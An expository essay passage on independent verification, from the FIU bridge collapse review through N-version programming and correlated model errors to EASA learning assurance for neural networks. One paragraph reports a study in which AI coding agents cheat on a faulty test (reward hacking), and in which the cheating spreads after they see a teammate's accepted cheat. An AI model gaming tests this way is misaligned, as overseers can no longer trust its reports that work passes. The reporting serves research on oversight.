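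FIGG asked for bids on the review. Louis Berger, an engineering company, bid $110,000, including an analysis of the joints, and warned that a lower fee might mean less effort. Two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. The day after that warning, FIGG told Louis Berger that the scope was unchanged but the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger accepted and also agreed to finish in seven weeks instead of ten.

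Louis Berger used a different program from FIGG, as the rules required, but modelled only the finished bridge and not the stages of construction. It checked the forces in the struts but did not analyse the joints. Its engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money for it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had removed this work from the contract. Louis Berger nevertheless certified that the plans met all the requirements.

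Leaving out the joints probably mattered more than leaving out the construction stages. FIGG's model of the finished bridge gave a higher force at the joint that failed than any of its other models. If Louis Berger's model gave a similar force in member 11, its engineer could have found that the joint was too weak with only the short calculation above.

By IEEE's definitions, the review had a good deal of technical independence, because the reviewers were not the designers and used a different program, but it had little managerial or financial independence. FIGG negotiated the fee and the deadline, and Louis Berger chose what to examine to fit both. FDOT's *Preliminary Fact Sheet on FIU Pedestrian Bridge Collapse* says that the team designing and building the bridge was responsible for choosing the reviewer. MCM, which agreed to pay the fee, was also part of that team.

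The reviewer was also unqualified. In 2013, FDOT had turned down Louis Berger's application to work on complex concrete bridges because the firm's engineers lacked the required experience. FDOT's website later listed the firm as qualified by mistake, and neither FIGG nor FDOT checked. This failing is separate from a lack of independence, because a reviewer with no ties to the designer can still lack the skill to find a mistake.

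The NTSB concluded that a qualified reviewer might have prevented the collapse if FDOT's manual had required a check of the forces at every joint. It recommended adding that requirement and demanding proof of the reviewer's qualifications. Both changes are sensible, but neither affects who hires the reviewer or sets the fee. Louis Berger had already left out analysis of the joints, which its original scope included, and of the construction stages, which existing rules required. A longer list of compulsory checks won't achieve much if the designer can still bargain the fee down until the reviewer skips some of them.

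There was one more chance to get an independent opinion after the joint started cracking on 24 February. The cracks grew to more than 40 times the width that engineers often consider acceptable. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented a plan to retighten the steel rods inside member 11, and someone at the meeting asked for a peer review first. FIGG's engineer argued that no new review was necessary because retightening would return the span to an earlier condition and so didn't change the design. But the rods sloped at the same angle as the strut, so tightening them pushed the joint sideways harder than it clamped it. The bridge fell just after workers had retightened them.

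The NTSB disagreed with FIGG and said that an independent reviewer should have examined the plan. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that every organisation involved seemed to have assumed that the work must be safe if the designer approved it. Adding more organisations to a project provides no protection if they all make that assumption.

### Evidence that independent checking works

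The Miami case shows how an independent check can fail, but not how often such checks succeed. *Evaluating the effectiveness of independent verification and validation* (Arthur, Gröner and colleagues, 1999) describes a software experiment on this question, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. Two groups of developers each designed, wrote and tested a program from the same requirements. Only one group had independent checkers, who followed a method developed by the US Army. The researchers recorded the faults that each group found and removed in each phase of the work.

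The technical report on the experiment, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), says the group with checkers found errors earlier and took significantly less time on average to remove them. The group's finished program was also substantially more robust when the researchers tested it for correctness.

These results are encouraging, but comparing two groups can't separate the effect of the checkers from the skill of the developers. If the checking had no effect, the group that received it would still have had an even chance of being the more skilled one, and a more skilled group could easily do well on all three measures. Statistical tests on the individual faults don't solve this problem, because all the faults on each side come from the same group. With five pairs of groups, the groups with checkers would come out ahead in every pair by luck only once in 32 experiments.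 Even if the checkers helped, the study can't show that their independence was the reason. They were extra people looking for faults, and extra colleagues on the same team might have done as well. To test this, researchers would need a third group with the same number of internal checkers.

*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) examined software that updated the Space Shuttle's settings on the day of launch. Independent checkers had recorded 695 errors in its nine components. In the five components with complete requirements and design documents, they found 88 percent of the errors before the coding phase. In the other four, which lacked some documents, they found only 25 percent by that point.

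Finding errors early should save money. Neal and colleagues cite estimates that an error in a large project costs 20 times as much to fix during coding as during the requirements phase, and 100 times as much once the software is in use. They concluded that independent checking had reduced the project's costs. But they took the savings figures from earlier studies instead of measuring them, and they had no similar project without checkers for comparison. They also didn't rank the 695 errors by severity, so some may have been trivial. One of the researchers worked for Intermetrics, the company that had done the checking, so the study wasn't independent.

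Hunt quotes a 2008 NASA study that found estimates of the overall return ranging from 1.5 to 12, with no common method for calculating them. He also points out that most studies assume that every defect the checkers found would otherwise have reached users.

Hunt's formula shows how much depends on that assumption. He supposes that independent checking costs 30 percent as much as developing the software, and that fixing each defect in service costs as much as writing 100 lines of code. For 1,000 lines, checking costs as much as writing 300 lines, so it pays for itself if it prevents three defects from reaching users. Hunt assumes that there are seven to ten, which makes checking a good investment.

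But if the developer's own tests would have caught nine out of ten of these defects, at a tenth of the cost of fixing them in service, each defect the independent checkers find saves the cost of 19 lines on average (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10). The checkers then have to find about 16 defects per 1,000 lines to break even, and the checking loses money if they find only seven to ten.

Hunt still thinks independent verification is worth its cost, especially where lives are at stake. That is reasonable for such systems, because the cost of fixing a defect doesn't include the harm it could do. But the cost studies don't prove it, since none of them measured how many accidents the checking prevented.

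The Shuttle study suggests that a checker of a learned model should start work before the model is trained. Much of the model's behaviour depends on choices developers make before training, about which data to use and what counts as a correct answer. A checker who sees only the finished network is in a similar position to the checkers who had no design documents for four of the Shuttle components, and is likely to find mistakes late, when they cost more to fix.

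## Errors that the model and its checker share

A checker can have its own staff, budget and managers and still make the same mistake as the developer. Technical, managerial and financial independence describe how people organise a check, and do not guarantee that its errors are statistically independent of the developer's. Two checks are statistically independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances.

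In the hypothetical plant, the crack-detection model misses 5 of the 100 cracked welds. Suppose the plant buys a second model from another company, and it also misses 5 percent. If the two models' errors are statistically independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of the cracks, so one crack gets past both in about every four inspections. But some cracks may lie at an angle that returns hardly any sound. If both models miss the same five cracks for that reason, the second model catches none of the cracks the first one missed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same underlying reason, and it can happen even when the safeguards come from different companies.

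### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, the majority is wrong on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used a related arrangement in the A310, where two separate programs controlled the slats and flaps and the system disconnected if they disagreed.

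Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads radar echoes, checks them against 15 conditions, most of them geometrical, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

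The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If they had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. In fact, two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The students' shared schooling doesn't easily explain their common faults, because all those that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the angle at the chosen point can be either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on their order. Knight and Leveson blamed these faults on gaps in the students' understanding, not on the requirements, which they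 had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's programming process was casual and its testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results.

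In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said they had followed the method as Avizienis himself had published it, and could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for statistical independence. UCLA had counted identical faults, but programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated. Their strongest evidence came from a separate experiment with 20 programs, led by NASA, which used a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed those programs, which included one of the critics, also found that the failures were not independent.

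Knight and Leveson had the better case on independence. It is less clear how far their result extends, because students wrote the programs in all of these experiments and the programs were small. Redundancy can still help when failures are not independent. In Knight and Leveson's data, majority voting among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, an 18-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, voting would have reduced the rate to about one in a million.

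Knight and Leveson objected mainly to relying on N-version programming for the failure rates that aviation requires, around one per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify assuming that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

### Why separate versions fail together

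Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never communicate, and attributed this to some inputs being harder than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of all potential programmers whose version would fail on x.

1. Pick two versions at random. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and because the picks are separate, both fail with probability θ(x)².
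2. The overall chance that both fail is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that occur in use.
3. The overall chance that a single version fails, p, is the average of θ(x).
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The average of θ(x)² is therefore p² plus the variance of θ(x).

This gives

P(both fail) = p² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Independence predicts p² alone. A variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and they match the prediction only if every input is equally difficult.

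Suppose that 99 percent of inputs carry a 0.001 chance of error and 1 percent carry a chance of 0.5. Then:

- p = 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599
- p² = 0.000036
- P(both fail) = 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

Two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost all of these joint failures occur on the difficult 1 percent of inputs. Majority voting among three versions reduces the overall failure rate only from 0.6 to 0.5 percent, because on a difficult input the majority is wrong half the time, just like a single version. Adding more versions doesn't reduce the rate further. On an input where more than half of all possible versions would fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

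Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they too used hypothetical figures. Their formula also gives an average over all possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair may do much better. For example, two programs whose faults affect different inputs never fail together.

A checker is more useful if it tends to fail on different inputs from the model. By the same algebra, if the checker uses a different method, with its own difficulty for each input, the probability that both fail is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which can be negative. With the figures above, but a different 1 percent of inputs difficult for the checker, both fail with probability 0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about 0.000011. This is about 230 times less likely than when the same inputs are difficult for both, and also less likely than if their failures were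 independent.

### What learned models have in common

Knight and Leveson's programmers shared a set of requirements and some education, but learned models can share much more. Two companies might train crack detectors on the same public recordings, which include few cracks in thick pipes, and both detectors would do badly on thick pipes. Both detectors might also inherit the weaknesses of the same base model, a general-purpose network that developers adapt to a particular task. Or the companies might tune their detectors on the same benchmark, correcting the errors it exposes and leaving the rest.

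*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two language models are both wrong, they are more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they have the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size. One closely related pair gave the same wrong answer on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong.

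Correlated forecast errors are weaker evidence of shared bias than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Overlapping training data is one suggested explanation, but each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so forecasting the same outcomes can also make the errors correlate. Two people who both say that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads will have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias.

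A repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment, this time with AI programmers, avoids this problem because each input has a correct answer that the program could have computed. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original requirements to 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

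The most common mistake was again geometrical. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 1 contains the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

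Using a different coding tool helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65 percent of pairs from the same tool and 55 percent of pairs from different tools.

Ron and colleagues are nevertheless enthusiastic about voting, because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. This comparison overstates the benefit, because one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting was much less effective against shared mistakes, and 32 percent of the groups failed at least once, compared with 44 percent of single programs.

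### The builder's tests and a fresh verifier

When an AI agent writes both a program and its tests, a second agent could check the work. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April studied whether the second agent finds more faults and whether it needs to be a different model. They used three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They wrote the first service themselves and had models from two other developers write the others. Each service came with a specification, a correct reference program and a set of deliberate faults, with 46 faults across the three services. Every fault passed a small set of visible tests but failed a larger hidden set.

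The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and tests from the specification. A verifier then wrote new tests without access to the builder's conversation or tests. In the main arrangement, the verifier worked first from the specification alone and then read the code. Sion and April ran each service five times.

| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% |
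| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code together | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 85.1% |

The main verifier detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and the other 34 equally often. If there were no real difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. Where the verifier did better, the builder had typically programmed a subtle rule correctly but never tested it. In the payments service, for example, a key stops a repeated request from charging a user twice, and it has to stay valid if the user logs in again. The builder's tests never caught a fault that tied the key to a single login.

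GPT-5.5 found 13 of the faults less often than the Claude verifier did, and it found none more often. A different provider's model may still be useful as a checker, since Sion and April compared only one pair of models and GPT-5.5 may be worse at this task. GPT-5.5 also used only about 70,000 tokens (units of text) per run, compared with 126,000 for the Claude verifier, so it may have done less work.

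After the runs, Sion and April found a defect in the software they used to run the tests. It called every test without arguments, so tests that needed them failed on every program, including the correct ones. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. A builder had already pointed out the cause when it rejected some of the failures. Rescoring the tests with the defect repaired did not change either conclusion, but the defect was itself a common-cause failure because all the verifiers depended on the same software. If release had depended directly on the main verifier's tests, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs, and in eight even with the defect repaired.

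The fresh context may not explain the entire improvement from 85.1 to 95.4 percent. The verifier also spent more effort, and it received the altered copies of the program that its tests had missed so that it could add better tests. Giving the builder the same budget and the same copies would separate the effect of the fresh context from the effect of this extra help. On the loans service, the builder and the same-model verifiers did equally well.

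The study has a bigger limitation as evidence about shared errors: all 15 of the builder's programs were correct. The verifier therefore had no misreading of the specification to repeat, so the study measured gaps in the builder's tests but couldn't measure how often the builder and verifier would make the same mistake.

Keeping agents' contexts separate may also stop bad behaviour from spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. With one OpenAI model, 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them then cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, so the effect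 depends on the model. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would start and spread this way in practice.

### Which differences help

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways of making programs different. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 programming problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers then had groups of five programs vote, and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures the groups achieved.

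| What varied | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, but even groups of different models achieved less than half of the possible gain. The best pairing of models produced correct programs 97 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the best single model without voting. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's theory if those inputs are harder.

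Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, help to explain why a different model may add so little. They studied pairs of language models judging whether claims were true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

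With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different model families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim 8.9 percent of the time, almost as often as the 9.8 percent for same-family pairs. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

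The invented plant can illustrate the effect of these correlations, although nobody has measured such correlations for crack detectors. If two models each miss 5 of the 100 cracks and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both miss about 2.0 of the same cracks on average. With a correlation of 0.26, they both miss 1.5, still far more than the 0.25 expected if their errors were independent. A second model from the same family that missed only 2 percent would reduce the shared misses to 1.2, even at the higher correlation. Engineers who choose a checker for its different origin, without considering its accuracy, could easily pick the worse one.

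The experiments therefore give moderate support to using a different model, provided it is about as good, but little support to changing only the programming language or the prompt. One small study gives some support to checking in a fresh context.

In theory, the best way to check a model is with a different method, because the two may not have difficulty with the same inputs. For example, a hand calculation would have exposed the shear error in Sleipner A. It used only the balance of forces on the wall, so badly shaped elements couldn't affect it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) applies a similar principle to AI systems for engineering. Learned models propose actions, fixed rules check them, and a validated physics calculation determines whether they are accepted. The researchers work for the company that built the system, but their reasoning is sound as long as the physics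 calculation doesn't depend on the same faulty data or assumptions as the learned models.

The plant can test for shared errors directly by running both of its models on the same 100 welds with known cracks. If each model misses five and the misses fall at random, the two will share three or more misses in only about one in 1,700 tests. An overlap that large would be strong evidence of a shared weakness, even if the two developers had no contact with each other.

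## What a learned model is checked against

Di Francesco's case for independent verification depends on a similarity between neural networks and finite element analysis. A finite element program solves Ku = f for the displacements u, often by improving an initial guess step by step. Developers train neural networks with similar iterative methods, and much of the computation in both is multiplying large matrices. Nobody can follow the arithmetic of either on a large problem, but engineers can read the output, such as a stress in a wall or a mark on a scan. Di Francesco acknowledges that finite element analysis applies physical laws, while neural networks fit statistical functions.

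A contributor to NAFEMS's *How much can we really trust artificial intelligence* similarly says that machine learning is going through the same history as physics simulation. The University of Twente's *Machine Learning in FEA* (2021) describes an earlier stage of that history, when engineers worked through small finite element analyses on paper and could see how the inputs became outputs.

That transparency disappeared as the problems grew, although an engineer could still do each step by hand. The same is true of a network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. With enough time, an engineer could repeat the whole calculation for one scan and get the same output, but would still need something to compare that output with to know whether the weld was cracked.

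### Putting an answer back into the equation

In finite element analysis, a result can be checked against the equation it is meant to solve. Suppose two springs are joined end to end, with one end fixed to a wall. Each takes 100 newtons to stretch by 1 millimetre, and someone pulls the free end with 50 newtons. A program calculates that the joint between the springs has moved 0.5 millimetres and the free end 1.0. Both springs have then stretched by 0.5 millimetres and pull with 50 newtons, so the forces balance everywhere.

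If the program had reported 0.9 millimetres for the free end, the second spring would pull with only 40 newtons, and the forces at the joint and at the free end would each be out of balance by 10 newtons. A checker can therefore detect a wrong answer, even in a model with a million joints, without knowing the right answer or how the program got its result.

The output of a learned crack detector can't be checked this way. The detector turns a scan into a score, such as 0.12, and leaves the weld unmarked because the score is low. Physical laws govern how sound travels through steel, but the network doesn't solve those equations, so a checker can't substitute 0.12 into them to test it. Someone has to examine the weld in another way to find out whether it is sound.

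A mesh can be too coarse even when the forces balance, and the coarse mesh used for Sleipner A would have passed a force-balance check. Engineers test for this by refining the mesh. For many problems, mathematicians have proved that the results approach the exact solution of the equations as the mesh gets finer, often at a known rate. A network's average error also usually falls when developers give it more data or more parameters, but no theorem guarantees that its output for a particular weld will converge to the correct value.

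In a simple structural problem with firm supports, only one set of displacements balances the forces, so every good step-by-step solver should find it. Training also proceeds step by step, but it aims for a low average error on the training examples, which many different networks can achieve about equally well. Two training runs that start from different values may produce networks that agree on nearly all the training scans but disagree on a new one.

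The comparison therefore describes the arithmetic accurately, but not what a checker can do with the result. Di Francesco's conclusion that someone should verify learned models still stands, but the verification has to rest on different evidence. He partly accepts this, since he says that neural networks generalise well to new data from the same source, which is interpolation, and suggests that other kinds of model may suit decisions that engineers must explain.

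### Surrogates have a reference answer

The likeness is much closer for surrogate models, because the slower calculation still exists. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, built a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Someone checking the network can run both programs on any new flight and compare the altitudes. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe how Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account.

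If a surrogate for a finite element model predicts the movement of every joint, the checker can also multiply the stiffness matrix K by the predicted movements and see whether the resulting forces balance the applied loads. This usually takes far less computing than solving the equation. However, the same imbalance can correspond to very different errors in the predicted movements, depending on the stiffness. An unbalanced force of 1 newton corresponds to an error of 0.001 millimetres in a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per millimetre, but to an error of 1 millimetre in one with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre.

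Comparing a surrogate with the simulation only verifies it. Suppose the true shear at the end of a wall is 100 units and a simulation as bad as Sleipner A's gives 53. A surrogate that always comes within 2 percent of the simulation would reproduce it almost perfectly and still report only 52 to 54. The surrogate's own error may also add to the simulation's. To validate the surrogate, engineers have to compare it with measurements.

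*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman et al., 2025) considers how far the established guidelines for physics simulations apply to learned models of physical systems. It identifies several difficulties in applying them and offers 16 recommendations for building and documenting learned models.

The main reason to accept a surrogate is speed, and developers often exaggerate it. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research on learned solvers. Of 76 articles reporting that a learned solver outperformed a standard numerical method, 60 used a weak baseline for the comparison.

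In a hypothetical example, a surrogate takes 1 second and is wrong by 1 percent. A conventional solver on a very fine mesh takes 1,000 seconds and is wrong by 0.01 percent, so the surrogate looks a thousand times faster. But on a coarser mesh, the conventional solver might take only 2 seconds and also be wrong by 1 percent. At equal accuracy, the surrogate is only twice as fast, and an engineer might reasonably give up that advantage to keep a solver whose errors are easier to estimate.

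### Data in place of written requirements

The crack detector has no slower calculation to be checked against, so its checkers need to know what it is supposed to do. For conventional aviation software, checkers can use the written requirements. Under DO-178C, developers should trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, to find missing functions, and trace the code back to the requirements, to find functions that nobody asked for.

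If a conventional program is required to mark every crack deeper than 2 millimetres, a checker can find the line of code that compares the depth with 2. A neural network has no such line, because training has spread the effect of the requirement over many stored numbers, each of which also affects everything else the network does. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that people can't interpret the individual numbers, which limits any attempt to link them to requirements.

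Aviation engineers also measure how much of the code their tests have run. If a program has a separate branch for pipe walls thicker than 30 millimetres, and no test involves a thick pipe, the measurement shows that the branch never ran. In a typical network, every scan passes through the same multiplications, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage and the measurement no longer helps find what the tests missed.

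More detailed requirements won't solve the problem, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator. If engineers could specify the correct output for every possible scan, they could probably write a conventional program to produce it. In practice they give a broad instruction, such as to find the cracks, and the labelled recordings supply the detail, so Adelard concludes that the training data are, in effect, the specification.

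A mistake in the labels is then a mistake in the specification, and a test that uses labels from the same source can't reveal it. In the hypothetical plant, analysts who read every scan miss eight cracks in a hundred. Suppose equally accurate analysts label the developer's test recordings, of which 100 contain cracks, and they label eight of those as sound. The model marks 90 of the other 92 and none of the eight. Its detection rate appears to be 98 percent (90 of 92) but is actually 90 percent (90 of 100). In a plant with 100 cracked welds, the managers would expect about two misses and get ten, at an expected cost of £200,000, compared with £160,000 for the analysts' eight misses.

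The labels for a test need to come from something more reliable than the practice the model will replace. Engineers can cut welds open, or make specimens with flaws in known positions, as in the trial of the Box software for the US nuclear regulator. Both methods are expensive, which limits the number of cracks in the test.

Learning from data also makes errors harder to correct. When a conventional program misses one type of crack, a programmer can often change a few lines and leave the rest alone. To correct a network, the developer usually adds recordings of that type of crack and retrains it, which can change the output for every other scan. Adelard points out that retraining is likely to introduce new errors, so the developer has to repeat all the tests.

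### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) accepts that engineers may not be able to describe a learned model's behaviour fully by breaking system requirements into smaller ones. It therefore proposes learning assurance, in which the developer takes planned, systematic steps to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The evidence must also show that the model performs as required, including on new inputs and under disturbances.

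EASA set out objectives for this in a 2024 concept paper. In November 2025, it formally proposed detailed specifications in NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which none does. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts.

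Engineers often draw a development process as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. For machine learning, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) uses a W-shaped process, taken from an earlier report, that adds a second descent and ascent for data and training. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes damage detection in ultrasonic images among its examples. Pipe owners don't have to follow the W-shaped process, but the weld-scanning model could go through the same steps.

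The developer begins by declaring an operating domain, the range of conditions in which people may use the model. For the weld scanner, this might include walls 10 to 20 millimetres thick, certain steels and weld shapes, a probe frequency, a surface temperature and a surface finish. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, observes that EASA makes the domain central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on defining it. Defining the domain is difficult because the developer may omit a condition that matters. If the domain doesn't mention paint, for example, a scan through thick paint could satisfy every declared limit and still be unlike anything in the training data.

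Next, the developer sets requirements for the data and checks the recordings against them. The recordings have to be correctly labelled and represent the whole domain. Covering every combination of conditions quickly becomes impossible. If the developer divides each of the six conditions into four bands, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations, so 500 recordings of cracks leave at least 3,596 combinations without one. The developer has to argue that many of these gaps don't matter, perhaps because surface temperature affects the echoes in much the same way in every steel. A specialist in ultrasonics can challenge that argument without understanding the network.

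EASA expects training records that connect each version of the model to its data, settings and software. These let a checker confirm, for example, that no test recording was included in the training set, which would inflate the results. A developer who wants credit for the reliability of the training software has to qualify it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA would rather minimise reliance on that software and concentrate on the finished, fixed model.

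The developer then verifies the trained model on data not used in training. EASA wants performance measures suited to the task, tests under difficult conditions, and a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. The weld scanner's test set should include shallow cracks, cracks at awkward angles, and scans in which the probe made poor contact with the pipe.

The last stage covers the implementation, because the program that goes into service may differ from the one the developer trained. A developer might train the weld scanner on a powerful computer and then compress it to fit a portable instrument by storing its numbers less precisely. If the instrument marks scans that score at least 0.500, a scan that scored 0.503 on the original computer might score 0.498 on the instrument and go unmarked. The developer has to compare both versions on the same scans to show that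 such changes don't degrade the model.

This process involves two kinds of independence. The test recordings have to be separate from the training recordings, and the W-shaped process includes a step called "independent data and learning verification" in addition to the developer's checks on training and implementation. Separate data don't guarantee a separate checker, because a developer can hold back a fifth of its own recordings and run the test itself. For the weld scanner, an outside laboratory would ideally make its own specimens and keep them secret. If the developer saw the results for each specimen and retrained the model to improve them, the laboratory would need new specimens for the next test.

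### How well the methods work

EASA commissioned a two-year research project to find out whether developers could meet these objectives with existing tools. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues reported the results in *MLEAP* (May 2024). They tried methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding aircraft damage such as dents and lightning strikes, and helping drones avoid collisions.

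They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. They dismissed few of the methods they tested and found the results encouraging. But no method could isolate even some of those factors, so an expert still has to interpret each result. The methods gave no useful results on speech data.

They also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model could do on new data than on the data in hand. One of the simplest bounds shows both the appeal and the difficulty. Suppose training chooses among N possible models using n examples drawn at random from the conditions of use. With 95 percent confidence, the chosen model's true error rate is no more than its error rate on those examples plus

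√(ln(20N) / 2n)

The term grows with N because a training process that selects from more models is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck. If the model has k adjustable numbers and each can take 256 values, N is 256ᵏ. With 10,000 invented recordings, the bound gives the following results.

| Adjustable numbers in the model | Possible increase in the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percentage points |
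| 100 | 17 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 53 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,665 percentage points |

The last row is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. Galibert and colleagues used more refined bounds and found that these could be precise for networks of moderate size but were inconclusive for deep neural networks, which have many layers. They also warn that, on some measures behind such bounds, models with better scores generalise worse.

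A separate test set avoids most of the difficulty. If the developer fixes the model before anyone tests it, N is 1, and 10,000 random test scans give a margin of only 1.2 percentage points, however large the network is. This is a strong practical argument for using an outside laboratory with its own test data. But the margin applies only to the average error under the conditions that produced the test scans, not to the error on a different kind of pipe.

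An average can also fail to show which errors the model makes. The target for the aircraft-damage task was 95 percent accuracy, and Galibert and colleagues ask how the other 5 percent is distributed. Suppose the scanner in the hypothetical plant detects 95 percent of cracks and misses five. If each missed crack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a £20 million leak, the expected cost is £10,000. If the five are deep cracks with a 1 in 100 chance each, it is £1 million. A useful requirement for the weld scanner would therefore set separate detection rates for cracks of different depths.

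Galibert and colleagues compared statistical tests, mathematical proofs and expert judgement as ways of assessing robustness. With current tools, engineers can mostly verify only local properties, such as whether the output stays the same when a particular scan changes slightly. The project sensibly recommends combining the methods, but combining local results still leaves most possible scans unexamined.

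### Judging the process or the product

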